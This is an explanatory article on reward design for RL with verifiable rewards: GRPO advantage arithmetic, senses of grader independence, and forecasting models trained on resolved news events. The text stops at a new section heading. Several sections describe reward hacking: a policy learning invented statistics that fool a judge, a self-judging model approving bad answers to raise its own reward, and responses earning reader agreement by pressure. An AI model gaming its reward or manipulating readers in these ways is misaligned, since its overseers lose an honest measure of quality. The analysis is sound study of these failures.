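# Reward signals for free-form language tasks in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

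## How the training works, and what it means for a reward to be independent

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the attempt right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the right ones become more likely. This has worked very well in mathematics and programming. But much of what people want from a language model is free-form text, such as essays, advice or political analysis, which no program can mark. Developers who want to train on such tasks have to get the reward from somewhere else. The substitutes differ widely in what they measure and in how easily a model can score well on them without writing better.

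The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, its weights (billions of adjustable numbers) define a probability distribution over the texts it could produce. A response is one text drawn from that distribution, including any written reasoning that is scored along with the answer. The grader, which can be a program, a formula, a person or another model, gives the response a number called the reward. Training adjusts the weights to increase the average reward. Rewards only rank texts the policy has already produced, without indicating how to improve them.

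In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains against the reward model's scores. In November 2024, *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of training, replaced the reward model with a checking program and introduced the name RLVR. It used about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and exact instruction following, with a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for anything else. Others had already done much the same for mathematics alone. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained a base model using only rule-based rewards, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models still go through large amounts of RLHF.

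### One training step, with numbers

Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The training compares each reward with the reward that was expected. The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the expected reward with an extra network about as large as the policy. GRPO instead has the policy answer the same prompt several times and uses the group's average reward as the expected reward.

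Say the prompt is an arithmetic problem and the policy writes four responses. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and returns the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. Subtracting the group mean of 0.5 leaves +0.5 for the right responses and −0.5 for the wrong ones. The standard deviation of the four rewards is also 0.5, and dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1, which the update uses in place of the raw rewards.

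| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Effect on its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | up |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | down |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | down |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | up |

Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a response receives that response's advantage. The update therefore raises the probability of every token in responses 1 and 4, given the text before it, and lowers the probability of every token in responses 2 and 3. This is crude, because a pointless detour in response 1 would be reinforced as much as the decisive step, and a sound line in response 2 would become less likely. The hope is that these errors average out over many prompts, because sound steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Two mechanisms limit how far the model moves in a single update. One caps the incentive to change any token's probability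 by a large amount, and the other penalizes drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation of the rewards in a prompt's group of responses is exactly the factor that scales the update for that prompt. If one response in a group of four is right, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, about two in three groups of eight contain no right answer. Across a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are all right or all wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation,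 which would leave the advantages in the example at +0.75 and −0.25.

This arithmetic matters more when the rewards come from something less exact than an answer key. A grader's generosity does damage only if it varies between responses to the same prompt, because adding the same amount to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. The division can also magnify small differences. If a grader gives four essays 0.70, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.69, the advantages are about −0.45, +1.34, +0.45 and −1.34, as large as the ones that separate right from wrong sums. If the gaps between those scores are just noise in the grader, GRPO trains on the noise as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

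### What a program can check, and what it can't

In mathematics, DeepSeek-AI had the model put its final answer in a box, so that a simple rule could extract it and compare it with the correct one. The comparison has to treat equivalent forms, such as 8/5 and 1.6, as the same answer. In programming, a compiler runs the submitted code against a set of test cases. *Tulu 3* added instructions with checkable constraints and used a separate verification function for each type of constraint. None of these checks assesses the reasoning that led to the answer, so a response that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still earns the full reward.

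The mathematical check works because the response contains a short answer to extract, the answer key existed before the response did, and matching the key is close enough to having done the task. An essay on the causes of the First World War has no short answer to extract and no key, and thousands of good essays on the subject would hardly share a sentence. A program could count the words or check that the essay mentions Sarajevo, but a bad essay passes those tests as easily as a good one. Advice is arguably even harder to check, because its quality depends on what happens to the person who follows it compared with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

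Many tasks are harder to check than arithmetic but easier to check than an essay. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists chemistry, healthcare, engineering, law, biology, business and economics as fields that rule-based checking does not naturally reach. Many questions in those fields do have a correct answer, but it can be worded in so many ways that a program can't reliably recognise them all. This is a much milder problem than having no correct answer, and it needs a different remedy. Writing is much harder to check. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, calls it "extremely unverifiable", and DeepSeek-AI conceded that a dependable reward for it is hard to construct.

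### Outcome grading and response grading

Outcome grading scores a response by a fact that someone can establish without judging the response. In response grading, a grader reads the response and judges how good it is.

Suppose the prompt asks whether the central bank will cut its interest rate at next month's meeting, and why. The policy writes that a cut has a 70% chance and gives two paragraphs of reasons: inflation is falling, hiring is weak, and the governor hinted at one in a recent speech.

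One way to score this response is to wait for the meeting. A common formula sets the reward to the natural logarithm of the probability the response assigned to what happened, which is about −0.36 if the bank cuts and −1.20 if it doesn't. This grades only the outcome, so nobody has to read the two paragraphs, and a response that said 70% for a bad reason would get the same reward. The reasoning matters only to the extent that better reasoning tends, over many questions, to produce better probabilities.

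A rubric, by contrast, is pure response grading. Somebody writes a list of criteria for this prompt: the response cites the latest inflation figure, considers why the bank might wait, explains the bank's mandate, and gives a probability that fits its own argument. A judge (a language model that reads the response) finds three of the four satisfied, so the reward is 0.75. The rubric can assess the "why", which the event could not, but the reward stays at 0.75 whatever the bank does.

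When a reward uses a reference answer, a text that the trainer treats as correct, its classification depends on where that text came from. If the reference is a note that an economist wrote before the meeting, and a judge rates how well the response agrees with it, the reward is response grading with the note as an aid. If the reference is the bank's own published explanation of its decision, the case is mixed. What the bank said is a fact that can be established without the response, but a judge still has to read the response and decide whether "hiring is weak" matches "labour market conditions have softened". Checking a sum also combines an independent fact with a matching step, but there the matching is so mechanical that it takes almost no judgment.

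The model being trained can also supply the reward. The trainer can ask the policy to grade its own response, which is a form of response grading with the least independent grader available. Or the trainer can measure the probability the policy assigns to the reference text after writing out its reasoning. This second reward is another mixture of independent and dependent parts, because the reference is fixed from outside but the probability comes from the policy being trained.

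Finally, the trainer can measure how the response changes a reader's forecast. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a cut at 50% before reading the response and 65% after, and the bank then cuts. By the same logarithmic formula, the reader's score improves from −0.69 to −0.43, and the response receives the difference of 0.26 as its reward. This reward is also a mixture, because the event determines how the forecast is scored, but the response affects that score only through the reader's reaction to the prose. If the trainer instead asked the reader how convincing the response was, that would be plain response grading with a person as the grader.

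### Four senses of independence

A trustworthy reward can't be completely independent of the model, because it has to depend on the model's response to favour a good response over a bad one. A coin toss is the extreme case of an independent reward. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model, on synthetic arithmetic problems using coin tosses as the reward. They prove that such a reward carries no information about which answers are correct.

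Some models improve even when the rewards are random. One checkpoint gained 13.7 percentage points on average over 16 runs, while a slightly earlier checkpoint, trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, gained 2.9. Mao and colleagues attribute this to abilities that the later checkpoint already had and that almost any training could bring out. A rise in test scores is therefore weaker evidence for a reward than it looks, at least without a random-reward run for comparison. Random rewards are still a poor way to grade responses, because every useful reward depends on the response. If independence is worth wanting, it has to be a property of the standard used to judge the response. Independence in this sense can mean at least four things, which people tend to confuse.

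Parameter independence means that the reward for a given response stays the same when the policy's weights change. A suite of test cases has this property because the same code gets the same result after the policy is updated. A reward model can have it too, even if it makes mistakes. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), a reward model compares each response with an expert's reference answer. Its weights are separate from the policy's, so updating the policy doesn't change it. A policy that grades its own responses lacks parameter independence because each update also changes how it grades.

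*DeepSeekMath* describes a borderline case, a version of GRPO that periodically retrains the reward model on fresh samples from the policy. The reward model then changes in response to the policy, but through its training data and not through shared weights. Parameter independence applies only to the reward. The advantage in GRPO always depends on the policy, because it depends on the policy's other responses to the same prompt.

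Label independence means that the fact or answer used to judge a response was determined without reference to that response. The answer key of a mathematics dataset meets this condition. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also meets it. The paper trains a model to forecast news events, and a separate process, the resolver, establishes what happened without access to the forecasts. Labels are not independent when a trainer with no answer key samples eight responses and treats the most frequent answer as correct, because the standard then comes from the responses themselves. If five of the eight share a mistake, that mistake is treated as the correct answer.

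Rubrics are hard to classify as independent or not. In the checklist method of *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the criteria from the prompt alone before training, and the trainers then leave them unchanged. The criteria are therefore label-independent, but a judge has to read the response to decide whether it meets them. Every reward has to compare the response with a standard, so the concern is how much discretion the comparison leaves to the judge. The judge has almost no discretion over "contains exactly three bullet points" but a lot over "considers why the bank might wait."

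Causal independence means that the response cannot change the outcome that scores it. A forecast about a meeting that has already taken place is causally independent, and Turtel and colleagues train only on events that had resolved before training began. In the central bank example, however, the trainer scores the reader's forecast, which the response changes. This is not necessarily a defect, since advice is meant to change what people do, but it allows the model to earn reward in ways that a past event would rule out. A model rewarded for the reader's agreement can earn the same reward by informing the reader or by pressuring them. A forecast can also lose causal independence if enough people read it before the event. For example, a widely published prediction that a bank will fail may contribute to its failure.

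Error independence means that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the policy's mistakes and remain so during training. This is the hardest sense of independence to achieve, and probably the one that matters most for free-form text. A resolver that occasionally misreads a news article comes close to it, because it makes its mistakes without seeing any forecast. Turtel and colleagues conclude that such mistakes add noise without creating a reward that the policy can influence. That seems right about the wording of a forecast, which can't affect a resolver that never reads it, but it slightly understates the problem of systematic mistakes. If the resolver tends to answer "yes" whenever the reports are ambiguous, a policy can learn to predict "yes" on the kinds of question that produce ambiguous reports, which will raise its reward.

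A model that judges its own work lacks error independence. Dash and colleagues point out that the responses easiest for a model to generate may also be the ones it is most overconfident about when it judges them. Freezing the judge doesn't fix this. In one of their experiments, the judge was a fixed copy of the starting policy. This made the reward parameter-independent, but training did not improve the policy's score on a test of instruction following, which was 73.9% before and 73.8% after. With a large outside model as the judge and the same checklists, the policy reached 84.0%. The outside model was also a better judge, so shared mistakes can't explain the whole gap.

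### How training breaks error independence

The clause "and stay so as training proceeds" is needed because training itself tends to create the correlation. For example, a judge might reject every bad essay except half of those that contain an invented statistic. If one bad essay in five contains such a statistic early in training, the judge's false-positive rate, the share of failing responses that it accepts, is 10%. But the accepted essays get positive advantages, which reinforce the invented statistics along with everything else in them. If every bad essay eventually contains one, the false-positive rate rises to 50%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

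This is an instance of reward hacking, in which the reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. Reward hacking requires no intent. GRPO raises the probability of any response that scores above its group's average, whether the score reflects quality or a quirk of the grader. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be in training, where it needs to be accurate on what the policy is currently writing.

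DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them succumb to reward hacking in long training runs. It had no alternative for general tasks, so it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that more steps may lead to hacking. Rewards computed by programs are safer but not immune, since a test suite will pass code that fails only on cases the suite doesn't cover. In *Tulu 3*, where the reward came from exact checks, policies that drifted further from the starting model usually had lower average scores across a wider set of benchmarks.

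### Information that the policy lacks

A grader may have information that the policy lacked, an advantage that is easy to mistake for independence. In Turtel and colleagues' system, the resolver reads news from after the forecast date, which the policy never sees. They call this the information gap and treat it as what drives learning. They contrast it with model judges, whose rewards come from re-evaluating information the policy already had.

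A grader's independence from the policy is separate from how much information it has. A judge from another company, with its own weights and quirks, may be quite independent of the policy but still see only the prompt and the response. It can assess whether an argument about the central bank reads well, but it can't predict what the bank will do any better than the policy can. Conversely, if the trainer gives the policy the following month's news and has it grade its own forecast, the grader is very well informed but has no parameter independence.

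The two advantages also protect against different failures. Information determines what the policy can learn from the reward, because a grader with tomorrow's news can correct a belief that the policy and every judge share today. Independence affects how long the reward keeps tracking quality as the policy is optimized against it. A judge without extra information can still help, because checking is often easier than writing. For example, a reader can notice that an argument contradicts itself without being able to write a better one. But such a judge can only examine the same material more closely, so it will miss any error that the material doesn't reveal.

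### When the reward contains the policy's weights

Parameter independence, unlike the other three senses, shows up directly in the mathematics. Write θ for the policy's weights, π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward. Training tries to maximise the expected reward, which is a sum over all possible responses:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y | x) · r(x, y)

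To find out how J changes with the weights, take the gradient ∇, the vector of derivatives with respect to each weight. If the reward has no θ in it, only the probabilities change. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the sum turns back into an average over responses that the policy actually writes:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y | x) ]

This is the policy-gradient identity, and GRPO builds on it. Training samples responses and raises each one's log-probability in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so GRPO can use differences from an average. The grader can be a black box because training doesn't require differentiating it. But the derivation assumes that ∇r = 0, as *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spells out.

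If the reward does contain the weights, write it r_θ(x, y). Both factors in the sum now change with θ, and the product rule adds a term:

∇J(θ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y | x) ] + E[ ∇r_θ(x, y) ]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) covers this general case, in which the weights affect both the sampling and the function being averaged. The first term still changes what the policy writes, while the extra term, E[∇r], changes the score a given response receives.

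A policy that judges its own responses can raise its reward by writing better or by approving more bad responses. Suppose half of its responses are good, and it approves all of those and 10% of the bad ones. Its expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Training could raise this to 0.75 by improving the writing alone until about 72% of responses are good, or by leaving the writing unchanged and approving half of the bad responses. The objective doesn't distinguish between the two. Dash and colleagues call this gradient coupling. When they trained a model on its own verdicts without safeguards, its score on the instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, while the reward it gave itself went up.

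The extra term is not always harmful, though. Zhou and colleagues reward the policy with the probability it assigns to a reference answer after its own reasoning. The extra term, E[∇r], then raises the probability of an answer that someone else fixed in advance, as ordinary supervised training would. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the reward measures how far the policy's predicted score for a text is from the correct score, and the extra term moves the prediction towards the correct one. Both rewards lack parameter independence but have label independence. Because the label is fixed, the policy can't raise the reward merely by becoming more lenient, as a self-judge with no outside label could.

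Deleting the extra term does not help much either. A training program can treat the score the policy gives itself as a constant and not differentiate it, which restores the simpler update formula. But the update still changes the weights that produce the score, so the grader will be slightly different at the next step, and the calculation no longer accounts for that change.

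## Forecasts scored by what later happened

When a forecast is scored after the event, the reward is computed without the policy's weights. Turtel and colleagues built a full training system on such rewards in *Future-as-Label*. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells training data of this kind, so they have a stake in the method. They have released the dataset and the trained model, so others can check the work.

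### From a news archive to a reward

The system starts from an archive of English-language news in which every article has a publication time. For each question, Turtel and colleagues freeze the archive at a chosen cutoff date and generate a yes-or-no question about something due to resolve later. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a later dataset built the same way. With a cutoff of 15 January, the question asks whether the Trump administration will announce an end or a pause to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026.

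The policy, which is the open model Qwen3-32B in *Future-as-Label*, receives only the question and some news from before the cutoff. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability.

The resolver is another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with frozen weights. It determines what happened without seeing the forecasts, and Turtel and colleagues discard any question it can't resolve with high confidence. This happens before training, so each question enters training as text with a label of 1 or 0.

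During training, the policy makes four separate forecasts for each question. The reward for each is the log score used earlier for the central bank forecast. The update subtracts the mean of the four rewards but, as in Dr. GRPO, does not divide by their standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues clip every forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999, because a forecast of zero for an event that then happens would otherwise score minus infinity.

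### Why honesty earns the most on average

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. It is strictly proper if no other answer does as well. To see that the log score qualifies, write q for the true probability and p for the stated one. The average reward is

q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). The slope is positive when p is below q, zero when they are equal, and negative when p is above q, so the average peaks exactly at the truth.

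Suppose the true probability is 0.7. On average, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.7 × (−0.357) + 0.3 × (−1.204), or about −0.611. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.7 × (−0.105) + 0.3 × (−2.303), or about −0.765. The 0.9 forecast scores 0.25 higher than the 0.7 forecast when the event happens but 1.10 lower when it doesn't, so the losses outweigh the gains even though the event happens 70% of the time.

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose the reward were the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, without the logarithm. If an event's true probability were 0.7, a forecaster who reported 0.7 would average 0.58, while one who reported 1 would average 0.70. Training on that reward would push every forecast to 0 or 1.

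The Brier score is another proper rule. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better, and its negative works as a reward. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues trained the same 120-billion-parameter model separately with five proper rules. The models trained on the Brier and log scores each did best on their own training score, but most of the differences were small, and the main comparison had only one run per rule. The forecasting company Mantic reports that training was more stable with the Brier score in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026. A likely reason is that the worst possible Brier reward is −1, while a log score with probabilities clipped at 0.001 can fall to −6.9.

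### The noise in a single result

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasting the true probability earns the best score on average, but each event happens only once. If the four forecasts for one question are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and the event happens, they earn −0.51, −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11, so training favours 0.9 most and 0.6 least. These scores would be the same whether the true probability was 0.7 or 0.2, so a single outcome can't show which forecast was right.

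The correction comes from similar questions, some of which turn out the other way. The table gives the advantages for both outcomes and their average if the true probability is 0.7.

| Forecast | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.21 | +0.59 | +0.03 |
| 0.7 | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| 0.8 | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.9 | +0.19 | −0.79 | −0.10 |

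An honest forecast scores better on average, but the advantage is small compared with how much scores vary from one outcome to another. The policy therefore needs many questions to learn from it.

In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) tried to measure how much noisy outcomes impair training. Levy trained a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, using three different rewards. The first scored the model against the true answer. The second treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew a single yes or no with that chance, and scored the model against the draw. The third rewarded only correct formatting. After training, the model answered correctly about 75% of the time with true answers and about 67.5% with the format reward alone. With random draws it averaged 65%, slightly worse than with the format reward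 alone.

That looks bad for the whole approach, but in an October 2026 note Levy expressed regret at having kept the division by the standard deviation, a standard step in GRPO, and said that keeping it weakens the outcome-based results. Turtel and colleagues leave this step out.

### How GRPO's scaling causes overconfidence

Dividing by the standard deviation only changes how much weight each prompt gets when rewards are right-or-wrong, but when outcomes depend on chance, it also changes which forecast training favors. In the example above, the four rewards have a standard deviation of 0.15 if the event happens and 0.52 if it doesn't, so division shrinks the penalties for overconfidence about three and a half times as much as the gains.

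| Forecast | Scaled advantage if it happens | Scaled advantage if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.40 | +1.14 | −0.64 |
| 0.7 | −0.38 | +0.58 | −0.09 |
| 0.8 | +0.50 | −0.19 | +0.29 |
| 0.9 | +1.28 | −1.53 | +0.44 |

Training now favors the forecast of 0.9 over the honest 0.7, as if the true probability were 0.89. Once the forecasts have moved up to 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the imbalance is larger and the same calculation gives 0.95, so the error compounds as training continues.

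Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, identified this problem and demonstrated it in two experiments. In the simpler one, a minimal model had to learn the fixed chance of a "yes" for each of 20 categories of question. Standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, pushed forecasts to the highest available value for every category above 50% and to the lowest for every category below 50%. They measured the miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which groups similar forecasts and averages the gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened. The error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. In the other experiment, a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, and the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

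The model favored the correct outcome on almost the same share of questions with and without the division, so a developer who checked only that share would have missed the problem.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, with the Brier score as the reward. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. When asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model called this extremely unlikely and then gave a probability of exactly zero. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards in each group cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%.

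But the modified version began to produce some responses that switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or broke off into fragments. Penalties for foreign-language passages, gibberish and missing explanations reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. ReMax, an algorithm that replaces the group mean with a separate baseline, produced the most accurate of the models trained on the 10,000 questions.

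Since then, *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has reported a controlled test on a larger model that searches for its own evidence. They trained it with and without the division, under both the Brier and the log score. The division made both scores progressively worse and left accuracy about the same. They also show that with more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can flatten the forecasts or shift probability between outcomes, so it doesn't always look like overconfidence. Mantic also leaves the division out, which is probably the right choice for anyone training on chance outcomes.

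### Replacing the outcome with a win rate

Removing the division removes a bias but leaves the noise. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) addressed the noise in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*. Their model had to estimate, at any point in an American football game, the probability that the team with the ball would win. Training on who won damaged the model's calibration. They replaced the result with an empirical win rate, the share of past games in which teams in a similar situation went on to win. With that target, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered without first reasoning became as well calibrated as the betting market.

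This seems to conflict with the results from Lightning Rod Labs, where training on single outcomes worked. Part of the explanation may be that every play in a game shares the same final result. A thousand plays from ten games contain only ten independent outcomes, so there is much less averaging than there would be with a thousand independent outcomes.

A win rate can still be measured independently of the response, but this requires many comparable cases. These exist for football but not for most political events, such as ceasefire negotiations. Even in football, a simple table-based estimator reached the same Brier score as the trained model, so the exercise is better evidence of how to train a calibrated forecaster than of any advantage of using a language model.

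Levy scored forecasts against a different substitute for the eventual outcome, the current market price, on 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions. Small models ended up closer to the market price than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a market price reflects only what bettors know on the day of the forecast, so unlike the eventual outcome, it can't correct a belief that the bettors and the policy share.

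### What training on outcomes achieved

Turtel and colleagues trained on 5,120 questions with forecast dates between July 2024 and the end of January 2025. They tested on 500 machine-written questions from February 2025 onwards and on 293 human-written questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. They compared the trained model with the untrained Qwen3-32B, with the median of seven forecasts from that model (the "ensemble"), and with Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large. Higher is better for the log score, and lower is better for the other two measures.

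| Test set and model | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Metaculus** | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.721 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B ensemble | −0.700 | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.683 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B | −0.574 | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| **Machine-written** | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.717 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B ensemble | −0.705 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
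| Qwen3-235B | −0.714 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B | −0.598 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The trained model has the best score on every measure, and its Brier score on Metaculus is 27% better than before training. But it started from a very low baseline. Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693, and the untrained model was barely better than that on one measure and worse on the other.

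The table lacks a tougher comparison, a forecaster who always predicts the base rate. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve yes. If the 293 test questions are typical, answering 30% every time would give a Brier score of 0.21, which is as good as Qwen3-235B's but clearly worse than the trained model's.

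The result on the machine-written questions looks weaker when compared with a constant forecast. In the company's later dataset, 28.5% of the test questions resolved "yes", so answering 28.5% every time would give a Brier score of 0.204 and a log score of −0.598. The trained model scored 0.198 and −0.598 on the earlier test set. If that set had a similar mix of outcomes, much of the model's improvement could come from learning that most questions resolve "no".

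Other results suggest that the training mainly improves how models state probabilities. In the comparison of scoring rules, calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the log score, but the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't rose only from 0.725 to 0.741. When Ye and colleagues gave their trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. More than half of that advantage remained when neither model had any articles. The trained model found more useful articles than the untrained one, but they improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016.

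Better-stated probabilities are still useful, and evidence suggests that models can forecast better than the base rate. Thinking Machines reports that the score of Mantic's model rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a Metaculus scale where a constant base-rate forecast scores 22.3. This put it slightly ahead of the best general models tested. Polymarket prices were still much more accurate than the 2025 system, with a Brier score of 0.151 against 0.190 for the system's best version on 1,265 questions (lower is better).

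### Are the resolver's errors only noise?

The policy's wording can't affect the resolver's mistakes, but even random mistakes change which forecast has the best expected score, so Turtel and colleagues are too generous in treating them as mere noise. If the resolver mislabels 5% of both "yes" and "no" outcomes, it marks an event with a true probability of 0.99 as "yes" only about 94% of the time, and 0.94 becomes the best forecast. For most forecasts the shift is small (0.70 becomes 0.68), but it discourages near-certain forecasts even when they are justified. An error rate of 5% is realistic. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, which describes a similar pipeline, a person checked 100 questions and estimated the resolver's error rate at 4.9%, with a confidence interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

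Discarding unresolvable questions can do more damage. News reports usually say when something happened but often don't say when it didn't, so a resolver may find "yes" easier to confirm than "no". Suppose 30% of the events asked about happen, and the resolver confirms all of those but only 60% of the cases where nothing happened. About 42% of the remaining questions will then resolve "yes", and a policy that learns from them will forecast 42% instead of 30%. The pipeline in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) dropped 2,095 of 4,763 machine-generated questions because its resolver couldn't settle them or disagreed with the original answer. The remaining answers were over 95% accurate, but that figure doesn't show which kinds of questions were dropped.

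The questions can also be unrepresentative. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined datasets in which a model wrote questions from articles about the result. One question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. On one such dataset, even weak classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy by exploiting shortcuts like this. Turtel and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by writing each question from news before the cutoff, but a question-writing model trained on later text could still favor topics that became important. The improvement on Metaculus, where people wrote the questions, is the best evidence that the policy learned more than patterns in how the model wrote questions.

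These biases do not let the policy change a recorded outcome, so the design keeps its parameter, label and causal independence. Error independence is only approximate, because the policy can learn to predict the resolver's regular mistakes.

### When later information leaks in

Leakage is a different failure, which occurs when information about the outcome is already available to the policy. The outcome is still independent of the response, but the reward no longer measures forecasting. Recalling the answer gets a higher reward than reasoning about it, so training reinforces recall, which is useless for future events. In testing, leakage makes a model look better than it is. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines the size of the leakage as the amount by which such a test understates the error the model would have without it.

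Outcomes can leak into forecasts through the model's own weights. Turtel and colleagues use only events that resolved after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues argue that cutoff dates are unreliable and that only a model's release date is a strict limit. By that standard a leak is possible, because Qwen3 came out in spring 2025, after the forecast dates of all the training questions. A leak would also have helped the untrained model, which had the same weights to draw on, though training might make a model better at using what it has partly memorized. Ye and colleagues trained only on events from after their model's release, which is safer.

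Articles can also leak information about later events, because websites update pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Turtel and colleagues drop articles with missing or ambiguous dates, but an article with a wrong date that looks normal would get through.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If a dataset contains only resolved questions and one asks whether a civil war will break out before 2036, the war must already have begun, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. Turtel and colleagues therefore limited the 2025 system's test set to questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also showed the model each training question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led it to memorise the outcomes.

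The surest protection against leakage is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live system in which agents forecast open questions and train on the Brier score once the questions are resolved. This rules out most leakage, but the agents get no reward until the outcome is known.

### The reasoning goes ungraded

The log score depends only on the final probability, so training on it improves the written reasoning only if better arguments tend to produce better forecasts. That connection can be weak. In the comparison of scoring rules, the five models had Brier scores between 0.165 and 0.173, but their average response length ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens. The model trained on the log score wrote shorter responses than the untrained model and made better forecasts.

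In football experiments by Singh and colleagues, training on the final probability made the model's written reasoning incoherent. They prevented this by excluding the reasoning from the update, so that only the forecast received a training signal. The reasoning then stayed intelligible, and the forecasts followed from it. This method can't improve the reasoning, though, which is a serious limitation if the reasoning is what people want.

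*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, raises the related concern that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalises the result. Bereket and Leskovec likewise caution that well-calibrated forecasts needn't reflect rigorous thinking about uncertainty in the text. This may not matter much to a user who only wants the number, but the explanation is most of the answer for someone who asked why the central bank might cut rates.

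One response is to grade the explanation separately. The 2025 system already did this to a small degree, since its penalty scorer could add a bonus for the quality of the explanation. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) goes further and argues for combining outcomes with rubrics, because a lucky guess may be correct and a well-supported forecast wrong. This would give the reasoning its own training signal, but it would also bring back a judge that reads the response and can make mistakes.

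## Forecasts written in words and matched to the event

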